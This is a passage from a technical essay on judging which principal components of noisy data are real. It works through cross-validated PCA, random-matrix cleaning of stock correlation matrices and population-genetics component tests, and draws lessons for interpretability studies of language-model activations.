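In the earlier example of seven concept vectors, estimation noise lowered the first share from 40% to 31%. The cross-half table roughly restores the original eigenvalues on average, but chance variation in its entries still spreads the eigenvalues apart and can make some of them negative. Errors common to both halves also remain. If both halves subtract the same noisy neutral reference, centring is still needed to remove it, and if one model wrote all the stories, its writing habits would count as signal.

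### Cross-validated PCA

Neuroscientists can use a related method because they can show an animal the same images twice. Bonner Lab's tutorial credits it to Stringer and colleagues (2019), who recorded 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 2,800 natural images. The method computes eigenvectors from the responses to the first showing, then projects the responses from both showings onto each eigenvector. The covariance between the two projections is the cross-validated eigenvalue. Activity unrelated to the images contributes nothing on average, so the eigenvalue for a direction of pure noise is about zero and sometimes negative.

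Stringer and colleagues found that the eigenvalues fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank. In such a spectrum, components 100 to 1,000 carry about as much variance as components 1 to 10, so there is no natural cutoff for the number of components. The eigenvalues of the tutorial's brain scans decline smoothly in a similar pattern, and the decline continues to higher ranks with 10,000 images than with 700.

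These eigenvalues have a bias of their own, because noise in the first set of responses still affects the choice of direction. The spiked model gives its size. For a signal of variance θ along one direction and independent noise of variance 1 in each presentation, the formulas for the sample eigenvalue and for the accuracy of its direction and scores combine to give a cross-validated eigenvalue of about

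θ − γ/θ.

With 200 stimuli, 4,096 units and θ = 10, the ordinary eigenvalue is 33.5 and the cross-validated one is 8.0, which is much closer to the truth. For θ = 5, the cross-validated value is 0.9. Cross-validation therefore shrinks weak components proportionally more than strong ones, which can make a spectrum seem to fall faster than it does. An exponent fitted to such a spectrum needs checking on simulated data with a known exponent and the same amount of noise.

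A language model gives the same activations each time it reads the same prompt, so running a prompt twice would not cancel any noise. The repeat has to be a different text with the same content, such as a new story about the same emotion. The choice of repeat determines what counts as signal. If the repeats are paraphrases, the signal includes everything the paraphrases share, including the topic. With stories on different topics, only the emotion and the common format count as signal.

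### Whether the component itself is stable

The first component's share of variance can be reproducible even when its direction is not. The direct check is to compute the component in two separate halves of the prompts and take the absolute value of the cosine between the two estimates, since an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. If the errors in the halves are unrelated, this cosine is about the squared cosine between either estimate and the true direction. In the example with 4,096 units, 200 prompts and θ = 10, halves of 100 prompts would give a cosine of about 0.12. That is ten times the typical value for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the shared direction is real, but each estimate is about 70 degrees from it. Activations that fill only 15 dimensions would give a cosine of 0.2 by chance, so the baseline should come from shuffled data.

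Two bootstrap resamples are a poor substitute for separate halves. Each prompt has a 40% chance of being in both, so the resamples share some noise and their components agree too well.

For a set of components, the equivalent check is to measure how much of one half's variance falls within the subspace found in the other. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) applies this check to gradients from three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These gradients measure how a model's error would change if its hidden state at a middle layer changed slightly. Bell split 400 text prefixes into halves of 200 and found the top 128 directions in the first half.

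| Model | Variance captured in the same half | Variance captured in the other half | Random 128 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 99.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The subspace that explains over 99% of the variance in one half explains only about twice as much as a random subspace in the other. Part of the 99% is automatic, since 200 gradients span at most 200 dimensions, and 128 of those would hold 64% of the variance even if it were spread evenly. The rest probably comes from a few prefixes with very large gradients, which would dominate the variance in their own half and be absent from the other. Bell concludes that the 99% describes the calibration sample, and that identifying a fixed subspace takes many more prefixes than the hidden state has dimensions. Gradients may be less stable than activations, so the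 result does not apply directly to activations, but running the same check on them would take little extra work.

Components can also be unstable within a subspace that is itself stable. The accidental covariance between the first two components tilts the first towards the second by a typical angle, in radians, of

√(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂).

With 50 prompts and true eigenvalues of 3 and 1.5, the typical tilt is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If the eigenvalues are 2.2 and 2.0, the formula gives 1.5 radians, but it assumes small angles and doesn't hold for one that large. The two sample components can point almost anywhere in the plane that the true ones span. Sometimes they swap places because the second happens to vary more in that sample, but more often each is a mixture of the two. It would take about 2,750 prompts to bring the typical tilt back to 11 degrees.

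The plane of the first two components is still well determined if the third eigenvalue is much smaller. If the first component is "valence" in one half and a blend of valence and arousal (how intense an emotion is) in the other, a researcher should therefore compare the planes before deciding that nothing replicates. The average squared cosine between two k-dimensional subspaces measures their overlap. It is 1 if they coincide and about k/p if they are random subspaces of a space with p equally variable dimensions.

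Error bars on the loadings of single components need similar care. If a component's sign flips or two components swap ranks between subsamples, the average loading can be close to zero even though the structure is the same every time. The usual remedy is to match components by cosine instead of rank, and to flip or rotate them into agreement before averaging. Matching also creates some agreement in pure noise, so the null has to go through the same steps. Hunter and colleagues did this when they compared their matched factors with those from shuffled traits.

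## What finance does with noisy correlation matrices

Investors encountered unreliable components long before interpretability researchers did. A fund that holds 500 stocks needs to know their correlations to spread its risk. Ten years of prices give about 2,500 daily returns (relative changes in price) per stock, so gamma is about 500/2,500, or 0.2. A shorter history would make the estimated correlations noisier, but ten years is long enough for the companies and their correlations to change.

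In the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor chooses the mix of stocks with the lowest variance for a given expected return. For standardised returns with correlation matrix C, the mix with the lowest variance overall has weights

w = C⁻¹1/(1′C⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of ones. Inverting C replaces each eigenvalue λ with 1/λ, so the combinations with the smallest eigenvalues get the most weight. These combinations seem almost free of risk, but the smallest eigenvalues of a sample are too small, so part of the apparent safety is an accident of the data. Explained-variance shares suffer from errors in the largest eigenvalues, and portfolios suffer mainly from errors in the smallest.

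### The noise band in stock correlations

*Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* (Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, 1999) compared the eigenvalues of a stock correlation matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The data covered 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days between 1991 and 1996, so gamma was 0.31 and the bulk edge was 2.42.

The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the edge. Its eigenvector had roughly equal weights on all the stocks, so it represents the market as a whole. It accounted for 15% of the variance, which leaves a variance of 0.85 per stock for everything else and lowers the edge to 2.06. Several other eigenvalues still exceeded this edge, so Laloux and colleagues treated the noise variance as a free parameter and got the best fit at 0.74. About 94% of the eigenvalues then fell inside the noise band, and the remaining 6%, about two dozen, carried 26% of the variance.

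Choosing the noise variance to fit the spectrum makes a good fit easier to get. A second test, with no adjustable parameters, compared the weights in individual eigenvectors with the normal distribution expected from pure noise. The weights in five eigenvectors from well inside the band followed that distribution, but those in the market eigenvector did not. This is good evidence that most of the band is close to noise, but it can't rule out weak factors. *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition* (García-Medina, 2026) shows that a weak factor spread over many stocks can have weights that look just as random.

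### Which components last

If a component reflects a real relationship between companies, it should reappear in later data. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues tested this in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001), using half-hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks from 1994–95 and daily returns of 422 stocks from 1962 to 1996.

In the half-hourly data, the largest eigenvalue was about 50, again some 25 times the edge. The corresponding portfolio's returns had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the S&P 500. This market component was so much larger than the other components above the edge that they were hard to interpret. Plerou and colleagues therefore regressed each stock's returns on the market component and computed a new correlation matrix from the residuals. One of the new components followed company size. Most of the others matched industries, such as banking,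 oil, cars and pharmaceuticals. One combined telecommunications, metal mining and banking companies that did much of their business in Latin America.

They then computed eigenvectors in separate time windows and measured the cosines between them. In the half-hourly data, the market eigenvector had a cosine of about 0.85 with its counterpart a year later. In the daily data, it still had a cosine of about 0.8 after 30 years, and the top two eigenvectors were stable for up to 20 years. Eigenvectors were less stable when their eigenvalues were closer to the edge.

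That decline doesn't show that the weaker relationships were short-lived. The daily windows had 965 observations, so gamma was 0.44. If a factor adds as much variance along its direction as the noise does (θ = 1), the spiked model gives a cosine of about 0.39 between the factor's estimated directions in two windows, even if the true correlations never change.

Some of the smallest eigenvalues also carried information. Their eigenvectors put large weights of opposite sign on the most strongly correlated pairs of stocks. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue was mostly Texas Instruments minus Micron Technology, whose correlation of 0.64 was the highest in the sample. A strongly correlated pair produces a small eigenvalue as well as a large one, and two nearly identical probes would do the same.

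### Clipping

The oldest repair based on random matrix theory is clipping, which Laloux and colleagues proposed in later work.

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample correlation matrix.
2. Keep every eigenvalue above the bulk edge.
3. Replace all the others with their average, so that the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) stays the same.
4. Rebuild the matrix from the new eigenvalues and the old eigenvectors.

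Suppose the correlation matrix of ten stocks over 50 days has the eigenvalues 4.0, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The edge is 2.09, so clipping keeps only the first and replaces each of the other nine, which sum to 6.0, with their average of 0.67. The inverse matrix gives the last eigenvector 20 times the weight of the first before clipping, and 6 times afterwards.

The result depends on where the edge is. The first component accounts for 40% of the variance, so the edge for the rest is 0.6 × 2.09 = 1.26. The second eigenvalue is now above the edge and is kept, and the other eight are each set to 0.59.

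Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) point out in *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* that clipping also leaves the large eigenvalues unchanged, although they are too high. Far above the band, the best replacement for an eigenvalue λ is about λ − 2γ.

### Linear shrinkage

Linear shrinkage needs no cutoff. It mixes the sample correlation matrix S with the identity matrix I:

Ĉ = αS + (1 − α)I.

The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + α(λ − 1), so the large ones fall and the small ones rise. In 2004 Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed how to estimate the best α from the data:

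α = 1 − (sampling noise)/(dispersion).

The dispersion is the average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues. The sampling noise is the expected squared error of S, summed over its entries and divided by p. Its estimate is the sum of the squared entries of yy′ − S over all standardised observations y, divided by n²p.

In the example the dispersion is 1.10, and for normally distributed returns the sampling noise would be about 0.24, which gives α = 0.78.

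| | Sample | Clipped at 2.09 | Clipped at 1.26 | Linear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Second eigenvalue | 1.3 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Share of first component | 40% | 40% | 40% | 33% |

The identity matrix is a crude shrinkage target for stocks, since nearly all stocks are positively correlated. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) describes other versions by Ledoit and Wolf, which shrink towards a matrix with the same correlation for every pair or towards one based on the market. Shrinking towards these targets preserves the common component and reduces the differences between pairs.

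### Rotationally invariant estimators

Clipping and shrinkage towards the identity both keep the sample eigenvectors and change only the eigenvalues. Methods of this kind are called rotationally invariant, because they assume nothing in advance about where the true eigenvectors point. The best possible choice has a simple description. If uᵢ is the ith sample eigenvector and Σ is the true matrix, the replacement eigenvalue with the smallest squared error is

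ξᵢ = uᵢ′Σuᵢ,

the true variance along the sample direction. Each sample eigenvector is a blend of true ones, so ξᵢ is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues. The ideal replacements are therefore even less spread out than the true eigenvalues.

If the last nine components in the example are noise, then under the spiked model the first true eigenvalue is about 3.8 and the true variance along the sample direction is about 3.7. Clipping leaves the eigenvalue at 4.0, which is too high, and linear shrinkage lowers it too far, to 3.3.

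Computing ξᵢ seems to require knowing Σ. But Ledoit and Péché found in 2011 that in large matrices it depends only on the sample eigenvalues:

ξ(λ) = λ/|1 − γ + γλg(λ)|².

Here g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − iη − λⱼ) over the sample eigenvalues λⱼ, i is the imaginary unit, and η is a small number such as 1/√p. For a very large matrix of pure noise, the formula returns 1 for every eigenvalue. For matrices of ordinary size, it makes the smallest eigenvalues too small. Errors there do the most harm to a portfolio, so Bun and colleagues add a correction for the smallest eigenvalues.

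They also checked the formula without knowing Σ. They treated each sample eigenvector as a portfolio, measured its variance over the following 60 days, and averaged the results over many periods. For 500 US stocks, these later variances closely followed the formula's predictions.

### Predicted and realised risk

Finance has a natural way to compare these methods. An analyst estimates the matrix from past returns, builds the lowest-variance portfolio and notes its predicted variance. The analyst then measures the portfolio's realised variance on later returns, which the analyst did not use to build the portfolio.

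Bun and colleagues derive that, when p and n are large and γ is below 1, the uncorrected sample matrix gives a predicted variance of (1 − γ) times the lowest variance achievable with the true matrix. The realised variance is 1/(1 − γ) times that minimum, so it exceeds the predicted variance by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 1.6 for γ = 0.2 and 4 for γ = 0.5.

Plerou and colleagues built portfolios from the 1994 correlations and measured their risk in 1995. The realised variance was 170% higher than predicted. By the formula, sampling noise alone would produce an excess of about 110%, so changes in the market probably contributed. When they kept only the 13 largest components and reset the diagonal of the matrix to 1, the excess fell to 25%.

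A poor portfolio can have a predictable risk, so Bun and colleagues compared realised risk, using 1,000 days of returns for 500 stocks and holding each portfolio for 60 days. With the raw matrix, the minimum-variance portfolio of US stocks had an annual volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 11.6%. Clipping reduced this to 10.6%, linear shrinkage to 10.5% and the rotationally invariant estimator to 10.4%. Ignoring correlations gave 15.0%. Across four kinds of portfolio in the US, Japan and Europe, the rotationally invariant estimator had the lowest or joint lowest risk in 11 of 12 comparisons. Its advantage over the simpler corrections was usually much smaller than the gain from correcting the matrix at all.

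Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, ran a similar test on the daily returns of 49 US industry portfolios from 1990 to September 2026. The table gives realised annual volatility for different lengths of history. The last two columns show realised variance divided by predicted variance for the raw matrix, first as measured and then according to the formula.

| Days | Raw | Clipped | Linear shrinkage | Rotationally invariant | Ratio, measured | Ratio, formula |
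|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23.5% | 11.9% | 12.0% | 15.4% | 44 | 30 |
| 120 | 13.0% | 11.8% | 11.6% | 12.1% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 250 | 11.8% | 11.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 11.6% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

With 60 days of data, the raw matrix did worse than an equal-weight portfolio of the industries, which had a volatility of 17.9%. The most sophisticated estimator also did poorly with 60 days, because 49 eigenvalues are too few to estimate g(λ) well when gamma is 0.8. With 500 days, clipping did slightly worse than the raw matrix. According to Rice, this is because clipping discarded real industry structure below the edge.

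Small matrices may gain little from such methods. *Squeezed Covariance Matrix Estimation* (2025) compares estimators by return per unit of risk, using ten assets with 20 months of history. Its random-matrix cleaners did not improve on the ordinary covariance matrix. Return per unit of risk also depends on noisy estimates of expected returns, so it is a less direct test than realised variance.

Other recent work uses the portfolio's variance directly. *Covariance Matrix Estimation for Positively Correlated Assets* (2025) reports that portfolios built with its shrinkage estimator had lower realised variance than those built with competing estimators, but that the results depend on the data set. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network to clean the covariance matrix by minimising the portfolio's variance.

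### Extreme days and changing correlations

Stock returns have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and calm periods alternate with turbulent ones, so a few turbulent days can dominate the correlation matrix. Bun and colleagues rescale each day's returns so that their squares sum to one across all stocks, before standardising each stock. The equivalent for activations is to scale every activation vector to length one before standardising each unit.

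The adjustment wasn't quite enough. The rotationally invariant formula fitted later variances best when gamma was 1.1 times the nominal p/n in Europe and 1.2 times in Japan, equivalent to having about 910 and 830 independent days instead of 1,000. Bun and colleagues attribute this to weak correlations between successive days. *How weak are weak factors?* (2025) uses weekly returns, in which extreme values are less likely to create false spikes.

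Correlations also change over time. The market component of Rice's industries explained 82% of the variance in the 250-day window ending in June 2012 and 30% in the one ending in September 2026. Some of the gap between predicted and realised risk comes from such changes, and correcting for sampling noise can't remove that part. With 500 days of data, realised variances were about 1.5 times what even the shrinkage estimators predicted.

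### Why factor counts disagree

García-Medina applied several tests to 417 S&P 500 stocks between 2005 and 2022, in windows of 834 days. A standard test by Alexei Onatski, based on unusually large gaps between successive eigenvalues, found one factor in most windows. García-Medina's own method found between 4 and 14, with a median of 7. It recalculates the noise variance from the median of the remaining eigenvalues before testing each component, and counts only components that spread over many stocks.

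In simulated data with four factors, the new method found about four and Onatski's test found one, which shows that the older test can miss weak factors. But the simulated noise had equal variance for every stock, and noise in real returns is uneven. Uneven noise can have a low median and still produce some fairly large eigenvalues, which the new method could count as factors.

In Rice's data for 2025, the number of eigenvalues above the noise edge depends on the procedure. The eight largest were 24.4, 5.0, 2.3, 1.55, 1.14, 1.04, 0.90 and 0.85, out of a total of 49. Three of them exceed the plain edge of 2.08. Rice first removes the market's half of the variance, which lowers the edge to 1.05, and five eigenvalues exceed that. Removing all five would lower the edge again, to below 0.7, and at least three more would exceed it. If the true eigenvalues decline gradually, the procedure has no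 obvious stopping point.

Rice also estimates the squared cosine between each of the five components and its true eigenvector, which measures how reliable the component's direction is. The estimates are 0.99, 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.59. The fifth component mixes agriculture, insurance and drinks, and Rice advises against interpreting it. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) notes that the first two or three components of a stock market usually have an economic meaning, and that earlier studies often found the fourth inside the noise band.

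### What carries over to activations

Interpretability researchers can treat a shared component the way finance treats the market component. If all the probes rise and fall together, or all the activations share a large common direction, they should remove that component before fitting a noise band to the rest. Plerou and colleagues could identify industries only after this step. Researchers still need to test the first component separately, because removing it assumes that it is real.

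Shrinkage is often better than counting. Any method that inverts a covariance matrix, such as whitening (rescaling activations to have equal variance in every direction) or a linear discriminant probe, gives the most weight to the least reliable directions, as Markowitz's formula does. Linear shrinkage works even with 200 prompts and 4,096 units, where the sample matrix has no inverse, but the rotationally invariant methods that Bun and colleagues tested require gamma below 1.

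Cleaning a matrix does not make every number computed from it more accurate. In one of Rice's simulations, one set of variables carried 0.436 nats of information about another. After Rice added 80 irrelevant variables, the uncorrected estimate was 1.494, while linear shrinkage gave 0.004 and the rotationally invariant estimator gave 0.114. Estimates using a correction designed for that quantity stayed between 0.433 and 0.440. A participation ratio likewise needs its own correction, and computing it from a shrunk matrix can introduce a new bias.

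The test on later data also has a direct equivalent for activations, the split-half estimate of held-out variance. Activations are easier to work with than prices in one respect, because a frozen model does not change and more data from new prompts is easy to collect, while each past period in a market has only one price history.

But activation studies rarely have an outcome as clear as realised risk. An investor wants low variance and can measure it from later returns. Held-out variance can show that a direction recurs in new prompts, but not that it represents valence or that the model uses it, and most papers claim more than recurrence. Plerou and colleagues could compare their components with existing industry codes, while interpretability researchers often name a component only after looking at the examples that score highest and lowest on it. Testing predictions about behaviour comes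 closer to measuring a real outcome. For example, Wu and colleagues tested whether adding a vector switches the model to the intended tool.

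## What genomics does with principal components

Geneticists want to know which principal components of a data set are real and what each one represents. Like interpretability researchers, they have no outcome as clear as a portfolio's realised risk to check their answers against. Since 2006 they have had a formal test for how many components are real, but researchers misinterpret some of the components that pass it.

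The data is a table with one row per person and one column per marker, a position in the genome where people differ. Each entry is the number of copies of a particular variant that the person carries, which is 0, 1 or 2 because everyone has two copies of most of the genome. A typical table has hundreds or thousands of people (n) and up to millions of markers (p), so gamma is large, as it is for raw activations.

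The leading components of such a table usually reflect ancestry, because people with common ancestors share variants across the whole genome. This is useful for studying population history and also matters in medicine. Suppose a study looks for markers that are more common in patients than in healthy people, and the patients happen to have more northern European ancestry. Every marker that differs in frequency between northern and southern Europe will then seem linked to the disease. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* calls unrecognised ancestry differences one of the main sources of spurious associations. Researchers usually correct for them by including the leading components as control variables in the regression.

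### A sequential test for ancestry

Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, turned the Tracy–Widom law into a test for the number of components.

1. For each marker, compute the mean count and halve it to get the variant's frequency f. Subtract the mean from the column and divide by √(f(1 − f)).
2. Compute the n by n Gram matrix of the people and its n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and scale these to sum to n − 1.
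3. Estimate the effective number of markers, p′, from the eigenvalues.
4. Compare the largest eigenvalue with the Tracy–Widom law for a noise table with n − 1 rows and p′ columns.
5. If it is significant, remove it from the list, rescale the rest, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with one dimension fewer. Stop at the first eigenvalue that is not significant.

The division in step 1 gives every marker about the same variance. It also matches how variants change in frequency, because the typical size of a random change from one generation to the next is proportional to √(f(1 − f)). If the sample contains K distinct populations, K − 1 components separate them, so two populations need only one. *Separation of the largest eigenvalues in eigenanalysis of genotype data* (2013) justifies the test under a different model of the data and conjectures that the number of populations is one more than the number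 of significant eigenvalues.

Genotypes are not normally distributed, so Patterson and colleagues checked the test on simulated people from a single population. The results fitted the Tracy–Widom law well in 1,000 simulations with 100 people and 5,000 markers, and in another 1,000 with 200 people and 50,000 markers. They then applied the test to 189 people from 12 populations, using 2,790 markers. The table shows four of the components. The effective numbers of markers are approximate, inferred from the published eigenvalues and test statistics.

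| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Effective markers | Test statistic (5% threshold 0.98) | p-value for differences between labelled populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.36 | 11.9% | 64 | 76.1 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 8.20 | 4.4% | 280 | 106.9 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.7% | 2,200 | 2.0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.7% | 2,300 | 0.1 | 0.78 |

The test kept nine components. It did not use the population labels, so the last column is an independent check, and it supports the same cutoff. The ninth component explains only 0.7% of the variance but still separates populations, while the tenth explains almost as much and does not. An earlier analysis of the same data found only four components, using a rule that compares the eigenvalues with the pieces of a randomly broken stick and ignores the number of markers.

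The second component has a higher test statistic than the first because a large real component makes the remaining eigenvalues look noisier than they are. Removing that component and re-estimating the noise avoids the masking that affects ordinary permutation tests.

### The effective number of markers

The estimate in step 3 is

p′ = (n + 1)(Σλᵢ)² / [(n − 1)Σλᵢ² − (Σλᵢ)²].

It is the number of independent columns that would make noise eigenvalues as unequal as the observed ones. Dividing the top and bottom by Σλᵢ² shows how it depends on the participation ratio (PR):

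p′ = (n + 1)PR/(n − 1 − PR).

For large n, this is nearly the same as 1/PR = 1/n + 1/p′, which has the same form as Chun and colleagues' approximate law for the choice of prompts. The effective number of markers is therefore the PR corrected for the limited number of people.

The formula can be applied directly to activations. If 50 prompts give a PR of 20, then p′ is 51 × 20/29, or about 35, however many units the layer has. The bulk edge for 35 effective dimensions is 9.7% of the variance, compared with 2.5% for 4,096 independent units. A first component that explains 8% of the variance is therefore below the edge for 35 effective dimensions, though it would look highly significant if all 4,096 units were treated as independent.

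The estimate of p′ includes any real components that the procedure has not yet removed, so p′ starts too low and the first test is conservative. In the table above, p′ rises from 64 to over 2,000 as the procedure removes them. The formula also matches only the average squared eigenvalue. If the noise has a few dominant directions, its largest eigenvalue can exceed the Tracy–Widom threshold for p′ columns.

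### How much data a difference needs

Geneticists measure the difference between two populations with F_ST, roughly the fraction of genetic variation that lies between them. If a sample contains n/2 people from each population, the true first eigenvalue of the n by n matrix is about 1 + nF_ST. The markers act as the observations here, so the spiked model's detection threshold is nF_ST > √(n/p), or

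F_ST > 1/√(np).

For 1,000 people and 100,000 markers, the threshold is 0.0001, well below the typical value of 0.006 between northern and southern Europe. Patterson and colleagues predicted that most large human data sets would show some structure.

They tested the threshold on two simulated populations of 50 people each with 1,600 markers, where the threshold is 0.0025. Their test and STRUCTURE, a widely used clustering program, both nearly always found the populations above the threshold, but neither did so reliably below it. This suggests that the limit comes from the data rather than from PCA. Above the threshold, if the product np of people and markers is fixed, having more people helps more than having more markers.

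The same formula gives the smallest detectable difference between two equally sized groups of prompts, as a fraction of the total variance. With 200 prompts and independent noise in 4,096 units, this fraction is 0.11%. If the noise spans only 15 dimensions, it is about 1.8%.

### Linked markers and pruning

The theory assumes independent markers, but people inherit DNA in long stretches, so nearby variants tend to occur together. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. The effective number of markers, p′, accounts for some of it, because correlated columns make the eigenvalues more unequal, which lowers p′.

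That adjustment isn't always enough. Xu, Liu and Yao (2021), in *An Eigenvalue Ratio Approach to Inferring Population Structure from Whole Genome Sequencing*, simulated 2,504 people from 26 populations with 7.9 million markers. With unlinked markers, the test using p′ performed well. With realistic linkage, the same test gave 29 to 34 populations, even at a significance level of 0.0001. Using the actual number of markers instead of p′ gave more than 1,900 populations, with or without linkage.

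Xu and colleagues propose separating real components from noise using the ratio of each eigenvalue to the one before it. Noise eigenvalues at the top of the bulk are close together, so their ratios are near 1, but the ratio of the first noise eigenvalue to the last real one is lower. Their method got the right answer in 85% of the linked simulations and 27% of the rest. It also came close to the number of labelled populations in two real data sets, but that is weaker evidence because labelled populations can blend into each other or contain smaller groups.

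The more common solution is pruning, which removes markers until no two of those left are strongly correlated. In a typical case, *Bonobos Fall within the Genomic Variation of Chimpanzees*, the researchers dropped one marker at random from each pair with a squared correlation above 0.5, and also removed rare variants, before applying the Tracy–Widom test. Pruning can discard markers that carry information about ancestry. Patterson and colleagues instead keep all the markers, predict each marker from the one or few before it, and analyse the residuals. In simulations with blocks of identical markers, the uncorrected test failed badly, and this correction restored the fit to the Tracy–Widom distribution.

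### Significant components that are not ancestry

Linkage can also produce a component. Patterson and colleagues warn that if a study includes many markers from one tightly linked stretch of genome, a leading component will tend to follow the variants in that stretch. With 1,000 people and 100,000 markers, gamma is 100 and the detection threshold is θ = 10, which corresponds to a true eigenvalue of 11. A block of b identical markers has a true eigenvalue of b, so 12 of them are enough to exceed the threshold. Researchers can spot the problem in the loadings, because a linked block affects only its own markers, while ancestry affects markers throughout the genome.

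Other components came from how researchers collected or processed the samples:

- In data from African populations, the fourth component had San individuals at both ends. The cause was a group of relatives that the researchers should have removed.
- In a medical study, one component matched the plates on which the laboratory had processed the DNA.
- Poor DNA gives more missing readings, and people with many missing readings can appear as outliers.

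To check whether missing readings affect the components, Patterson and colleagues suggest replacing every reading with 0 and every gap with 1, then running the same analysis on the new table. If the new table's components are significant and resemble those of the real data, the gaps may have caused the components in the real data.

The number of significant components can also be wrong even when the first component is accurate. In a sample of African Americans, the test found dozens of significant components that Patterson and colleagues did not believe had any genetic meaning. The markers had been chosen to differ strongly between the parental populations, and recent mixing had left long stretches of linked markers. But the first component correlated at 0.995 with European ancestry as estimated by a specialised program.

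### Waves that come from distance alone

In 1978 Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began plotting principal components on maps. The maps showed smooth gradients across continents, which the researchers interpreted as traces of ancient migrations, such as the spread of farming into Europe. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that similar gradients arise without any such migration if people mostly have children with others who live nearby.

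In that case genetic similarity declines with distance. Suppose populations are evenly spaced along a line and their similarity declines linearly with distance. The squared genetic distance between two populations is then proportional to the number of steps between them, as in a random walk, and the components are the same cosine waves. On a two-dimensional map, the first waves appear as gradients in two directions and later ones as more complicated patterns.

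A real migration can also leave a misleading gradient. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* reports simulations by François and colleagues in which the main gradient was often perpendicular to the direction in which the population had spread. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) explains why such ambiguity is unavoidable. People's positions on the components depend only on the average time since each pair of genomes had a common ancestor, so different histories that produce the same average times give the same plot.

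*Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) builds the decline in genetic similarity with distance into the statistical model, so that the remaining components can show other structure. Concepts with a natural order, such as ages, dates or degrees of anger, need a similar baseline. If neighbouring concepts have similar vectors, a main axis and a curved second component will appear automatically, so neither is evidence of a special mechanism.

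### Results that change with the sample

Elhaik (2022) makes the broadest criticism, in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*. Elhaik represents populations as colours, with red, green and blue each at distance 1 from black along three perpendicular axes. With equal samples, the first two components explain almost 89% of the variance, but the distance from black to each colour in the plot is 0.82 instead of 1. With unequal samples, a researcher can make black appear closest to any of the three colours by choosing the sample sizes.

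In a dataset of 200 black samples, 10 red, 10 green and 5 blue, red and green each contribute about twice as much variance as blue, so the first two components mostly cover the red and green axes. Blue lies almost entirely along the third component, which the plot omits. It therefore appears less than 0.1 from black, and a reader could conclude that black descends from blue.

Human data behaves the same way. When the sample had 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians appeared to be a mixture of the other three groups. When it had 10 Europeans and 15 East Asians instead, the Europeans appeared to lie between Africans and East Asians. Elhaik also shows that the plot with the highest explained variance isn't necessarily the most believable.

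*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, a short reply posted on GitHub by dshriner, reworks the colour example to separate two steps that the criticism conflates. Computing the components only rotates the data, which leaves every distance unchanged. The distortion comes from discarding the third component. Patterson and colleagues had already noted that the components depend on relative sample sizes.

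These points answer Elhaik's broadest conclusion, that PCA is of no use to population geneticists. Elhaik is still right on the narrower point that a two-dimensional plot from an arbitrary mix of samples is poor evidence about who descends from whom. The paper's call to re-evaluate 32,000 to 216,000 studies is based on an estimate of how many used such plots, not on finding errors in them.

Elhaik also makes two objections to explained variance itself. First, the share falls as the sample grows, which Elhaik takes as a sign of declining accuracy. Sampling theory predicts this fall, since small samples inflate the leading shares. Second, Elhaik argues that components explaining about 1% of the variance are no better than noise. Whether that is true depends on the size of the table. For 1,000 people and 100,000 unlinked markers, the bulk edge is only 0.12% of the variance, so a 1% component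 is well above it.

Elhaik also reports that controlling for components made association studies worse, but the evidence on this is less clear. Yao and Ochoa (2023) note in *Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies* that earlier comparisons with the main alternative, which models the relatedness of every pair of people, gave mixed results.

### Hidden batches in gene expression

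Gene expression studies measure how active thousands of genes are in each tissue sample. The readings also depend on the day, the technician and the chemicals used, and labs often keep incomplete records of these. Jeffrey Leek and John Storey introduced surrogate variable analysis in 2007 to find such batch effects without knowing their causes.

1. Remove the effect of the variable of interest, such as disease, from each gene's readings.
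2. Use a permutation test to find significant components in the residuals.
3. For each component, find the genes that follow it, and compute a new component from the original readings of those genes. This is the surrogate variable.
4. Include the surrogate variables as controls when testing each gene for an effect of disease.

Step 3 returns to the original readings because a batch effect may be correlated with disease, and the residuals no longer contain the correlated part. In an emotion study, step 1 would subtract each emotion's mean activation. Large components in the remainder could reflect story length, setting or point of view. But if every fear story used one template and every joy story used another, no analysis could separate emotion from template.

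### Which variables belong to a component

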